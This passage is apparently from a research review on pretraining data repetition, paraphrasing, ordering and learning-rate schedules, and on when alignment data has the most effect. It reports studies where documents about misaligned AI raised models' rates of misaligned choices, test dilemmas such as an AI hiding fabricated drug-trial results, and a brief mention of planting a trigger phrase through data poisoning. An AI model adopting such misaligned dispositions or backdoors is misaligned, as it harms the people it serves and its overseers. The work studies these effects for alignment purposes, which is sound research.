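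*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also increased the amount of distinct data with model size, but mixed it with web text. The best repetition count rose slightly with model size and ranged from 3 or 4 for medical text to 5 or 6 for mathematics. The paper concludes that a small model's best repetition count is a safe estimate for a larger model, provided both train on the same number of tokens per parameter.

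A developer who generates more alignment documents for each larger model can probably repeat them as many times as in the proxy run. With a fixed corpus, the larger model may need fewer passes, but additional ordinary text can offset this. In the German experiments of Sedova and colleagues, the best fraction of training data to draw from a 50-million-token corpus fell from 9.5% for a 101M model to 1.9% for a 539M model. If both figures are for full runs of about 100 tokens per parameter, each model made roughly 20 passes over the corpus, or about 1 billion tokens in total.

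The type of text also affects how many passes it tolerates, but the evidence conflicts. Li and colleagues found that more predictable sources, meaning those with lower loss, tolerated more passes. Chai and Xiong found that results got worse after fewer passes on such sources, especially code. Generated alignment documents are probably more predictable than ordinary web pages, so the first finding suggests they can be repeated more than web pages, and the second suggests less. The findings may differ partly because Li and colleagues mixed each source with web text, while Chai and Xiong trained on each source alone.

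Training settings can also change how many passes over the data a model can make before its loss rises. When Li and colleagues began lowering the learning rate earlier in the run, the loss started to rise after fewer passes. Midtraining often uses a falling learning rate, so a proxy for midtraining should follow the same schedule as the target. Passes beyond the point of lowest loss may still help change the model's behaviour.

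### What is a paraphrase worth?

Alignment data often repeats the same content in different words. In the identity, a single pass over Tice and colleagues' aligned documents counts as one repetition, even though the model trains on thousands of versions of the same dilemma. Rewriting a short specification as many articles raises the same problem, because each article is neither new data nor an exact copy.

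In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) compared paraphrasing general training text with repeating it exactly, training models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. A 1.7B model paraphrased each document up to 16 times, in formats such as questions, tables and FAQs. They then estimated how many fresh tokens would have lowered the loss by the same amount.

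For both methods, the benefit levels off as the developer adds more text. The table gives the maximum benefit at 20 fresh tokens per parameter, calculated from the fitted constants. A value of 4 means that unlimited repetition helps as much as adding four more corpora of the original size.

| Model size | Ceiling for exact repetition | Ceiling for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 30M | 14 | 35 |
| 94M | 8 | 8 |
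| 600M | 4 | 0.7 |
| 7B (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

A test on the smallest models would strongly favour paraphrasing, but the 600M model gained more from repeating the originals. This is another way a proxy run can pick the wrong option. The 7B figures are much less certain because a 7B model is more than ten times larger than any model trained in the study.

Paraphrases may not become so useless. Qin and colleagues measured loss on original web documents, so a model trained on tables and question lists may have done worse partly because those formats differ in style from the test documents. Chai and Xiong also object to estimating the value of repeated text from a fitted scaling law, because small errors in the fit can greatly change the estimate. They calculated the value directly from measured losses and found that repeated tokens became more valuable as tokens per parameter increased,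 the opposite of what Qin and colleagues found.

Rewriting looks better on benchmark scores, at least when the mixture keeps some original text. According to Qin and colleagues, *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) found that rewritten web pages made pretraining about three times faster. In *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024), models trained only on rewritten pages scored 1.8 to 5.5 percentage points lower than a model trained on the originals. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found gains when synthetic text made up 10% to 90% of the mixture, with the best results at 60% to 80%. Structured teaching formats worked better than simple paraphrases, and variety mattered more than consistent formatting.

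These results concern general ability. In alignment data, new versions could add examples of a general disposition or make each rule of a specification appear more often. Too many versions could also do harm, since Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kazdan and colleagues which found that texts with the same meaning can cause overfitting even when worded differently.

Paraphrases also make Zhou and colleagues' correction ambiguous. To reduce a corpus like that of Tice and colleagues to a sixteenth, a developer could preserve the variety of scenarios by keeping all 2,671 with about 175 documents each, or preserve how often each scenario recurs by keeping about 167 with all 2,800 documents each. Sampling documents at random gives roughly the first option, but the second is closer to the correction's purpose. Running the proxy both ways would show whether the choice affects the measured uplift.

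## What is known about the order of ordinary pretraining data?

Two runs can use the same documents the same number of times and still produce different models if the documents appear in a different order. With ordinary text, the best place for a document depends heavily on how the learning rate changes during the run. Some researchers recommend saving the best data for last, while others recommend including it early. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the learning rate and the amount of that data used.

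### Why order can matter

The learning rate η sets how far each batch of text moves the model's parameters θ:

θ_new = θ_old − η g

Here g is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest. A learning-rate schedule sets how η changes during the run. Most schedules start with a short warmup. A cosine schedule then lowers the rate gradually until the end, while a warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it at its peak and lowers it only in the last part of the run. Lowering the rate reduces the random effects of individual batches, but also means that late text changes the model less.

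Later text also partly overwrites what a model learned from earlier text. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) measured the loss of finished models on their training batches in the original order. The models did about as well on early batches as on text they had never seen, and did best on later batches, though often not the last ones.

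A model may also need to learn some things before it can benefit from a document. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), researchers resumed training at 25%, 50% and 75% of a run and gave extra weight to examples that a reference model had learned at different times. At each successive checkpoint, the most useful examples were ones the reference model had learned later.

### Saving the best data for last

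In *Does your data spark joy?*, Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024) made an influential case for placing specialised data late in training. They trained a 7B model on 1 trillion tokens and gave small specialised datasets more weight near the end. This raised scores by up to 6.9 points on MMLU and 8.3 points on grade-school maths problems. The final phase worked best when it took up 10% to 20% of the run. But the improved model also trained on more specialised text than the control, so the gain combines the effects of the amount of that text and its timing.

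Other recipes give the final phase very different lengths. Bergsma and colleagues note that Feng and colleagues' 2024 study of two-phase pretraining got its best results by using high-quality data for the last 40% of training. The developers of OLMo 2 13B, an open model, used their high-quality data for only the last 5.7%.

In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5B-parameter models on the same 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from lowest to highest quality. With a constant learning rate, sorting gave clearly lower loss on high-quality text than shuffling. With the usual decay to one three-hundredth of the peak rate, most of that advantage disappeared, because the model saw the best documents when its weights were changing least.

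The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks. For the constant rate, the researchers averaged the parameters of the last six checkpoints, which reduces noise without making the updates smaller.

| Learning-rate schedule | Shuffled | Best data last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 49.1 | 49.7 | +0.6 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 50.6 | 50.3 | −0.2 |
| Constant, with checkpoint averaging | 49.9 | 51.0 | +1.0 |

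These differences are too small to support the theory by themselves. Sorting appears to help even with the cosine schedule, although it made the loss worse there. The loss curves are better evidence, since the benefit of sorting shrank steadily as the researchers made the learning rate decay longer or deeper. Sorted data worked best when the learning rate fell only to about a third of its peak.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found a similar interaction when the share of curated data was increased in the last 10% of training. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, this gave the best score of four configurations, but with a cosine schedule the score was slightly lower than without the extra curated data.

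### The learning rate can reverse the result

The clearest test comes from *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), which compares schedules with the same amount of mathematical text. The researchers pretrained a 630M model on 200 billion tokens of web text, then continued for 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or about 48% were mathematical text. At the 10% level, they could use only mathematical text for the last tenth of this stage, or start earlier and mix it with web text, for example in equal parts over the last fifth.

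When the learning rate fell throughout the stage, starting earlier with a mixture gave a lower final loss on mathematics than training on pure mathematics at the end. Pure mathematics at the end was better when the rate stayed constant or began to fall only as the mathematics arrived. The better option also switched between falling and constant rates in a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters.

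*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that mixing ordinary text back into the final stage of training improves performance on the target data. If the amount of target data is fixed, adding replay data means introducing the target data earlier, when the learning rate may be higher. Comparing replay fractions in a small run under one learning-rate schedule could therefore lead to the wrong choice of fraction for a larger run under another.

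Keeping the learning rate high after mathematics was added, then lowering it near the end, gave the best results. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the length of the decay, the best tested length was 10% to 40% of the period containing mathematics. These results are for loss on mathematics, and the best order for benchmark scores may differ.

Adding specialised data late and at a higher share doesn't always work. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* varied when specialised data entered training and how much of the mixture it made up. When midtraining started after 105 billion tokens, an 80% share of code-related data did much worse than a 10% share, although high shares worked better with an early start.

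### The case for including data early

*Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) argues that reasoning data belongs in pretraining and that later fine-tuning cannot replace it. The team, mostly at NVIDIA, trained 8B models on 1 trillion tokens. The control model was trained only on general text, while the others got 20% of their tokens from questions with worked answers in mathematics, code and science.

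The table compares the control with the model given the broadest mix of reasoning data. Both were later fine-tuned on the same high-quality reasoning examples and then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The tests differ between rows.

| Stage | Control | Reasoning data in pretraining | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 52.7 | 64.1 | 11.4 |
| After fine-tuning | 29.9 | 51.0 | 21.0 |
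| After reinforcement learning | 37.9 | 56.7 | 18.7 |

The advantage is large and remains after post-training. Akter and colleagues say that it widens at every stage, but their fine-tuning figure is an average over several models and datasets. For this pair of models, the gap grew after fine-tuning and then stayed about the same.

With twice the fine-tuning data, the control reached 34.0, still below the 37.3 of the weakest model pretrained on reasoning data. However, that model had also received about 200 billion tokens of reasoning text during pretraining, so the two models didn't see equal amounts of reasoning data. The learning rates also differed, with fine-tuning peaking at 0.000005, one sixtieth of the peak in pretraining.

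The experiment shows that using reasoning data in both pretraining and fine-tuning works better than using it in fine-tuning alone. It doesn't show that the data should come early in pretraining, because the researchers mixed it in throughout. Akter and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with what Blakeney and colleagues found about the last tenth of pretraining. To compare the two placements directly, researchers could train one model with the 200 billion tokens spread throughout pretraining and another with the same tokens in the last part, then give both models the same post-training.

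Fine-tuning can also change which learning-rate schedule looks best. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 1B and 8B models pretrained at a constant learning rate consistently did better after fine-tuning than models pretrained with decay. Since the best data order depends on the schedule, a developer who chooses both based on results from before fine-tuning may choose a combination that is not the best after it.

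### Can a formula predict the best position?

The mixture laws discussed earlier account for the proportions of the data but not its order. Bergsma and colleagues come closest to a scaling law for placement. Their formula predicts which part of a training run the finished model will retain data from best, and they propose putting the most valuable data there.

They start from AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. This setting, called weight decay, is written λ. The contribution of step i to the final parameters has the weight

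c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_(i+1) λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

where T is the last step. The first part is larger when the learning rate is high. The remaining factors are the shrinkage at every later step, so they favour recent text. But an update can also lose value because the rest of the model has changed since then. To allow for this, the formula multiplies the square root of the weight by t^m, where t is the fraction of the run completed:

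retention = √c(t) × t^m

The exponent m depends on tokens per parameter and on τ = 1/(ηλT), where η is the peak learning rate and τ is roughly the fraction of the run over which the optimiser averages its updates.

The table shows why the schedule matters so much. It gives the predicted retention at several points for an example where τ is 0.1, m is 1 and there is no warmup, with the best point in each column set to 1.

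| Point in the run | Constant learning rate | Linear decay to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| 95% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

With a constant learning rate, the best position is the end of training. With linear decay to zero, it is about four fifths of the way through, and the last few documents have almost no effect. So whether data should go last depends on the learning rate schedule, even when the model and data are the same.

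Bergsma and colleagues tested the idea on 610M models trained on 50 billion tokens. They put 5 billion tokens of code-rich text into a different tenth of the run each time and repeated this with three learning-rate schedules. For every schedule, the tenth that the model retained best was also the best place for the code. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, and the best position was just before the drop.

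They fitted the rule for m on models with 111 million parameters and used it to predict retention curves for models with up to 3.3 billion. The correlation between the predicted and measured shapes stayed at about 0.98, although the predictions of m became less accurate. This is strong evidence that small runs can help locate the best position, provided the developer accounts for the schedule, τ and tokens per parameter.

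However, the formula predicts the position, not the size of the benefit. Bergsma and colleagues found that the absolute level of retention was a poor guide when they compared optimiser settings. Like the mixture laws, the formula is based on loss, not behaviour.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, derived a law that does predict the final loss from the timing of high-quality data. In simplified form, it is

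excess loss ≈ T^(−s) + η × sum over the run of [recency × noise / batch size]

T is the length of training and s is a constant. High-quality data has less noise, and noise near the end does more harm because fewer updates remain to correct it. Under the law, the best data should therefore come last if the learning rate and batch size are constant. With an optimal batch size schedule, the position of the best data may not matter.

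The derivation is for linear regression, a much simpler problem than language modelling, and defines quality as the absence of random errors. Alignment documents may not fit this definition, because they differ from web text mainly in content. The language-model experiments tested a batch-size schedule, which improved average scores by 3.3 points on a 600M model and 5.3 points on a 15B mixture-of-experts model. These results support using smaller batches when the high-quality data arrives, but they don't test the law's predictions about data placement.

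### Does the best order hold in larger models?

The evidence is limited and somewhat mixed. Bergsma and colleagues tested their method on a 3.9B model that had already trained on 900 billion tokens. They trained it on 18 billion more, placing 1.3 billion tokens with extra mathematics either halfway through or at the end. The halfway placement worked better at all three learning rates they tried, consistent with the retention curve. But the differences were small, and testing two positions is not enough to find the best one.

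In the mathematics experiments, the general advice carried over between the two models, but the best length of decay differed. With an abrupt switch to the new mixture, it was 40% of the mathematics period for the 630M model and 20% for the 3B mixture-of-experts model. The reason is unclear because architecture, model size and the length of pretraining all changed.

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) compared the same data orderings in models of 14 million to 410 million parameters. They trained the models on 300 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted by word frequency, verb variety or the age at which people learn the words. Sorting made training more stable in the smallest models, but the difference had narrowed by 410 million parameters. A developer who tested only a 14-million-parameter model would probably overestimate the benefit for larger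 models.

Factors other than model size could also explain the change. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the 14M model saw about 21,000 tokens per parameter and the 410M model about 730. The benefit may have shrunk because the larger models were less overtrained. Sorting also changed when code, scientific abstracts and web pages appeared, so the effect may not come from the difficulty of the text.

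A difference in training schedule can look like an effect of model size, as in Llama 3. Meta added maths training problems at the end of pretraining and saw large gains for the 8B model but none for the 405B model. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final stage lasted only about three steps, at a learning rate close to zero, so it could hardly have learned from the new data. The larger model may also have had less to gain, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

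Some methods assume that a schedule transfers from small runs to larger ones. *RegMix-D* (2026) uses small runs to choose when to change the data mixture, then makes the changes at the same fractions of the larger run. This is reasonable when both runs have the same learning-rate schedule and similar values of τ and tokens per parameter. Otherwise, the two models can retain very different amounts of what they saw at the same fraction of the run.

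None of these studies tests a full range of positions at a fixed dose across several sizes of the same architecture. Running the ten-position code experiment at, say, 100M, 600M and 4B parameters would show whether the best position changes with model size and whether the benefit of finding it grows or shrinks.

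## When in training does alignment data have the most effect?

The best time to introduce alignment data seems to depend on which behaviour researchers test. Early data appears to improve a model's choices in moral dilemmas more than late data does, but late data works at least as well for teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. The evidence comes mainly from three studies, and in each of them the dose, the learning rate or the density (the share of alignment tokens in the part of training that contains them) changes along with the timing.

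### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of training

Maini and colleagues had used rewritten pages, refusal dialogues and safety labels from the first token of training. Sam and colleagues introduced the same data later. Their 1.7B models trained only on safe text until a chosen point, when the safety data was added and kept in until the end of the 600-billion-token run. Another model trained only on safe text for the whole run, which amounts to filtering.

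The models generated answers in two ways. In standard sampling, the model picks each token at random from its ten most likely candidates. Safe Beam Search instead uses the labels to discard risky continuations. The table shows which starting point gave the lowest attack success rate.

| Test | Standard sampling | Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
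| After further fine-tuning on maths | about 20% | 0% |
| Attacks optimised against each model | little difference | 20% or 60% |

In the last row, Safe Beam Search did better against attacks that an algorithm had tailored to the model when the labels were introduced later in training. This suggests that labels don't always work best when they are present from the start.

Sam and colleagues chart these rates without giving exact figures. After instruction tuning, every rate was below about 6%, so timing could make only a small difference. The rates varied much more after fine-tuning on maths, and the effects of timing were clearest there.

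The paper's descriptions of this result differ slightly. For standard sampling, the favoured start is between 20% and 60% of the way through training in the revised abstract, about 20% in the results section, and 0% or 20% in the chart caption. The first version's abstract has a general recommendation to start earlier. A start at 20% fits all of these descriptions, so it is the safest reading.

The error bands don't help much in choosing between neighbouring starting points, because they cover the randomness in sampling answers from a finished model but not the variation between training runs. Each starting point appears to have had only one run.

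Starting early didn't make the models overcautious under standard sampling. Models that got the safety data starting 0% or 20% of the way through pretraining complied slightly more often with harmless requests. With Safe Beam Search, these models refused slightly more harmless requests, but a larger share of their remaining answers was helpful.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell safe from harmful text using the models' internal activations. The classifiers did best on models that had received the labels from the start, but the differences were small. In the middle layer, all the scores fell between about 0.66 and 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

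### A later start also means less data

Sam and colleagues suggest that very early safety data may interfere with learning the basics of language and leave the model with shallow rules. A model that already has general knowledge could learn the same lessons more deeply. They expect timing to affect the labels differently, because the model needs many examples to learn reliably which text the labels mark.

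That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from the effect of dose, since starting 60% of the way through training may provide only 40% of the full amount of alignment data. Most of the Safe Beam Search results can be explained without timing, because the model that trained on the most labels was the best at using them.

The researchers acknowledge the problem but argue that timing must matter beyond quantity, because the models with the most safety data weren't consistently the safest. This doesn't follow, because more data isn't always better. Li and colleagues, for example, found that 4chan text helped less when it made up 20% of the data than when it made up 15%. If safety data has a similar optimum, starting it 20% of the way through training would look best even if timing had no effect. With one run per starting point, noise could also produce the pattern.

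When safety data starts later, safe text takes its place in the earlier part of training, so the model also learns less about harmful subjects overall. Every model that received safety data kept receiving it until the end of pretraining, so the experiment can't show whether early data has a lasting effect by itself. Testing that would take a run in which the safety data stops early, for example after the first fifth of pretraining.

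### Throughout, in midtraining or in the last billion tokens

Tice and colleagues varied when they added their documents about AI systems to the training of 6.9B models. One model received them throughout pretraining and midtraining, another only in midtraining (roughly the last 9% of the run), and a third only in the final 1 billion tokens.

The table shows the share of misaligned choices on the questions that had matching documents. The last column shows results for models without a system prompt, which is an instruction that tells the assistant what role to play.

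| Position of aligned documents | Dose | Density | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0 | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion tokens | about 1% | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | about 1% | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Final stage only | 0.5 billion | 50% | 0.9% | 15.2% |

In the base models, documents had a larger effect when added later in training. This was also true of documents about misaligned AI, which raised the rate to 51% when spread throughout training, 67% when added in midtraining and 74% when added in the final stage. The order was the same for questions without matching documents.

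Post-training changed how the models ranked. The rate of misaligned choices rose by 4 points for the model trained on aligned documents throughout, by 18 points for the model trained on them only in midtraining, and by 14 points for the model trained on them in the final stage. One likely reason is recency, since the final-stage base models had just trained on text that was half alignment documents before post-training added several billion tokens of other material.

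#### What the pairs of runs can show

The midtraining and final-stage models received the same 500-million-token mix of documents, so dose can't explain the 9-point gap between their rates after post-training. Position alone doesn't explain all the results either, because the midtraining documents came later than most of the first model's and earlier than the final-stage model's, but gave the worst result of the three. Possible explanations include density, which was about 50 times higher in the final stage, and the learning rate.

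The learning rate in the final stage must have been high enough to move the base model from 45% to 0.9%, so the result may not hold for documents added when the rate is close to zero.

The first model and the midtraining model received the same alignment data in midtraining, but the first had also received 5 billion alignment tokens earlier. These earlier tokens lowered the rate of misaligned choices after post-training from 24% to 13%, so early documents seem to have a benefit that later ones don't provide by themselves. Before post-training, the first model looked slightly worse, at 9.2% compared with 6.0%, so a proxy run that ended there would have made the early documents look unhelpful.

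Tice and colleagues emphasise that inserting alignment data late is efficient. Inserting it only in the final stage achieved about 90% of the improvement of inserting it throughout, with a tenth of the data. They also write that midtraining alone captures most of the benefit, which is true of the base models. After post-training and without a system prompt, however, it achieved only about half of the improvement.

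#### How firm is the ranking?

The difference between 13.2% and 15.2% is too small to settle whether documents should appear throughout or only at the end. With a system prompt describing a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant", the two models scored 9.3% and 9.4%.

The researchers repeated the three placements with AI-related text filtered out of the ordinary corpus. Here the ranking depended on the prompt:

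| Filtered corpus, after post-training | No system prompt | Told it is an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 15.6% | 10.6% |
| Midtraining only | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Final stage only | 11.9% | 14.5% |

There are 16 such comparisons across both corpora, both sets of questions and all four prompt settings. Insertion throughout beat the final stage in 14 of them, and midtraining alone came last in 15. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the 16 comparisons reuse the same six models, each trained once. The weak result for midtraining alone is probably real, since it appears with both corpora and the gap is often large. It is less certain that insertion throughout is better than the final stage, and insertion throughout had about eleven times the dose.

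The model trained on misaligned documents throughout pretraining became much less misaligned in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although these documents kept the same share of the data. No simple explanation based on when the documents were added accounts for this drop. The multiple-choice questions added in midtraining may have changed how the model answered the test. The researchers found no obvious error in their setup.

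### The same tokens, early or late

A more recent experiment comes closer to holding the amount of alignment data fixed. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of their training documents. In each comment, an imagined assistant reflects on the text above it in light of a constitution, a written list of values. The comments average 53 tokens and make up 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55%, of a 500-billion-token run.

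One 3B model received these reflections throughout pretraining, another only in the cooldown, the last part of the run, while the learning rate was falling, and a third in both. All the models then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, with answers written in the voice of the reflections. The researchers repeated this with 1.7B models trained on 100 billion tokens.

The main test of values uses dilemmas with two options, one of them risky. For example, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients keep access. The training data didn't target these dilemmas. A second test asks which of four actions complies with the constitution. The table shows how many points higher the model with reflections throughout training scored than the model with only late reflections.

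| Test | 1.7B, 100 billion tokens | 3B, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the risky option | about 4 | 19 |
| Hard questions on the constitution | about 7 | 14 |
| Resisting harmful requests | zero or slightly negative | zero or slightly negative |

At 3 billion parameters, a model trained with late reflections did no better on the dilemmas than one trained without reflections, but it was at least as resistant to harmful requests as one trained with early reflections. This fits the results of Sam and colleagues, who mostly tested harmful requests and found that a delayed start often did no damage.

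The result for the dilemmas is harder to reconcile with the large effect Tice and colleagues got from late documents. This may be because their documents describe AI systems in situations much like the test questions, whereas the reflections are mostly comments on ordinary web pages. A model might quickly learn how an AI behaves in a familiar scenario but need longer to learn values that it can apply to a new one. Nobody has tested this by placing both kinds of text early and late in the same model's training.

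The model with reflections in both places did about as well as the early model on values and as the late model on harmful requests. It also trained on every reflection twice, so part of the benefit may come from the extra training. Still, this evidence gives a developer who cares about both behaviours little reason to put reflections in only one place.

#### What else changed with the position

Holding the reflections fixed removes the largest confound, but others remain. The late reflections were much denser, because they had to fit into the cooldown. The late model also learned from them while the learning rate was falling, whereas the early model saw most of its reflections at the peak rate.

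One confound remains because of how Minder and colleagues matched the data. The late model had already trained on the documents once. When they reappeared in the cooldown, they served only as context, and the model learned only from the reflections. The early model learned from each document and its reflection together.

Separating reflections from their documents may matter a lot, and it could explain some of the apparent effect of timing. A separate 1.7B experiment kept the reflections throughout training but stopped the model from learning from the harmful documents around them. The model then followed the constitution about as poorly as one without reflections, while its resistance to harmful requests improved slightly. Placing reflections late in training had much the same effects. The two setups aren't equivalent, though, because the late model had learned from the documents earlier.

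The advantage of early reflections also depended on post-training. On the dilemmas, it appeared only when the post-training answers matched the style of the reflections. When post-training used ordinary answers to the same prompts, the finished assistant lost most of the benefit.

#### Why the gap grew

Minder and colleagues conclude that the advantage of starting early grows with the pretraining budget. Their results are consistent with this, but they tested only two scales, which is too few to establish a trend, and several things changed between them. The larger model had 1.8 times as many parameters, five times as many training tokens and about five times as many reflections. It also had a different architecture and was trained on 167 tokens per parameter, up from 59. Any of these differences could have increased the advantage.

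The comparison still shows that proxy runs can mislead. All the 1.7B models behaved similarly on the dilemmas, so a developer relying on them would have concluded that placement hardly mattered. The smaller models may have behaved alike because they couldn't handle the dilemmas well enough for their answers to reflect their values.

### Equal doses at several positions

A cleaner experiment would change only when the model sees the alignment documents. For example, a developer could train versions of a 1.7B model on 100 billion tokens each, including 500 million alignment tokens. Each version would get all its alignment data in a different tenth of the run, where it would make up 5% of the tokens. A control would get ordinary text instead.

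If the learning rate stays constant for the first nine parts, differences between those positions can't come from the learning rate when the model sees the data. The developer can then repeat the runs with a steadily falling rate. If the best position moves, as it did for Bergsma and colleagues' code-rich text, the schedule is at least partly responsible.

Density needs its own test. The same 500 million tokens can fill half of a short stretch or a small part of a long one:

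| Length of the stretch | Density |
|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 50% |
| 10 billion | 5% |
| 50 billion | 1% |
| 100 billion (whole run) | 0.5% |

If all the stretches except the last have the same midpoint, differences between their results mostly reflect density. The comparison is worth repeating at more than one position in training, because *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* found that high densities of code worked better with an early start. Alignment documents may not follow the same rule, since the final stage in Tice and colleagues' experiments worked well at a density of 50%.

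#### What it would cost

This experiment needs little compute by the standards of the studies above. Sam and colleagues used 32 GPUs for six to seven days, or about 5,000 GPU-hours, for each run of 600 billion tokens. At the same speed, a run of 100 billion tokens would take roughly 830 GPU-hours.

The ten versions also take less compute than ten full runs if each branches off from a saved checkpoint of the control just before its alignment data begins. The version with data in the last tenth needs a tenth of a run, the version with data in the tenth before that needs two tenths, and so on. Together they take 5.5 full runs, or 6.5 with the control. That is about 5,400 GPU-hours, roughly a quarter of what Tice and colleagues used for a single 6.9B model.

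Repeated runs would raise the cost, and smaller effects need more of them. If behaviour scores vary by 2 points between runs, as benchmark scores did on some corpora in the experiments of Magnusson and colleagues, two runs per position are enough to confirm a difference of 9 points. Confirming the 2-point difference between inserting the data throughout training and inserting it in the final stage would take about eight runs of each, which probably isn't worth the trouble for most developers.

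#### When to measure

All versions should have the same post-training, and the developer should test them both before and after it, since the best position for the alignment data can differ between the two tests. It would also help to test them again after unrelated fine-tuning, because a comparison made only before and right after post-training could miss the main benefit of early data. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, found that models with and without early exposure can look alike right after post-training and then diverge when training continues.

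#### Does the best position move with model size?

The studies by Sam and colleagues and by Tice and colleagues each used only one model size, so they can't show whether the best position for alignment data changes as models grow. Minder and colleagues used two sizes, but compared only reflections throughout the run with reflections at the end. They could see that the gap between those two options grew with model size, but not whether the best position had moved.

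Repeating the ten-position experiment on a 7B model would directly test whether the best position depends on model size, provided the larger run has the same shape of learning-rate schedule and a similar number of tokens per parameter. At 59 tokens per parameter, the 7B run would use about 410 billion tokens. Because that is more than the smaller run used, the developer could match either the number of alignment tokens (the dose) or their fraction of the training data, but not both. The two choices could give different answers if the best position depends on dose as well as size.

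## What happens when model size and the amount of alignment data vary together?

A forecast for a larger model usually has to account for two changes, because the amount of alignment data tends to grow with the model. Baines and colleagues tested this fairly directly by varying both. Their smallest model gained almost nothing from alignment data, whatever the amount. At 12 billion parameters and above, more data generally had a larger effect, but results at one size only roughly predicted results at the next.

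### Charter or profit

The test takes place in an invented port where AI clerks assign crews to trade runs. A clerk's motive is either to choose the cheapest crew or to follow a charter that never mentions cost. The charter first rules out crews that lack the necessary skill or specialty, or that have already made three runs that week. The job then goes to the remaining crew with the fewest runs that year, and three more rules settle ties.

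Each model went through three stages after its original pretraining:

1. **Midtraining.** One version trained on documents about clerks who follow the charter, such as memos, audit reports and blog posts. Another trained on documents about clerks who maximise profit. A control trained only on ordinary text.
2. **Instruction training.** Every version trained on the same 100 million tokens of general instructions and answers.
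3. **Ambiguous fine-tuning.** Every version trained on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price favour the same crew. These examples teach the task without revealing the motive.

The researchers then tested each model on 3,000 decisions in which the two motives favour different crews. The fine-tuning examples fit either choice, so differences between the versions come from midtraining.

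The design also avoids the repetition problem that affects many short runs. Every model made four passes over its documents, and each larger corpus contained all the documents in the smaller ones, so a higher dose only added new text. The doses below count all four passes, so a dose of 50 million tokens contains 12.5 million distinct tokens.

### Results by size and dose

The table shows how often each version chose the charter's crew. Uplift here compares the version with charter documents to the control. Gemma 3 is a family of open models from Google. GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is a mixture-of-experts model with about 110 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active.

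| Model | Dose | Charter documents | Profit documents | Control | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 million | 11% | 11% | 12% | −1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5 million | 11% | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50 million | 12% | 9% | 9% | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 million | 18% | 24% | 21% | −3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5 million | 39% | 24% | 29% | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19 million | 49% | 20% | 18% | 31 |
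| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 65% | 12% | 22% | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 million | 48% | 34% | 40% | 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19 million | 46% | 30% | 32% | 14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 million | 62% | 23% | 26% | 36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 75% | 12% | 43% | 32 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 20 million | 84% | 18% | 53% | 31 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 90% | 5% | 37% | 53 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | 89% | not run | not run | unknown |

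The GLM runs at 20 million tokens used an earlier training recipe, so they are not fully comparable with the others.

The 12B model shows the clearest effect of dose. One million tokens had no effect, although that is roughly 250 distinct documents, which was enough to plant a trigger phrase in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Instilling a motive may take more examples than planting a trigger. But the one-million-token run also had only about eight parameter updates at the batch size used, compared with about 380 at 50 million tokens. The grid can't separate the effect of having too few documents from the effect of having too few updates.

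The benefit of more text also depends on its content. About half the documents worked through a concrete case, and the rest described the practice in general terms. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked cases with the same number of tokens of general description, the 12B model's uplift at 50 million tokens fell from 43 points to 15.

### What would a small model have predicted?

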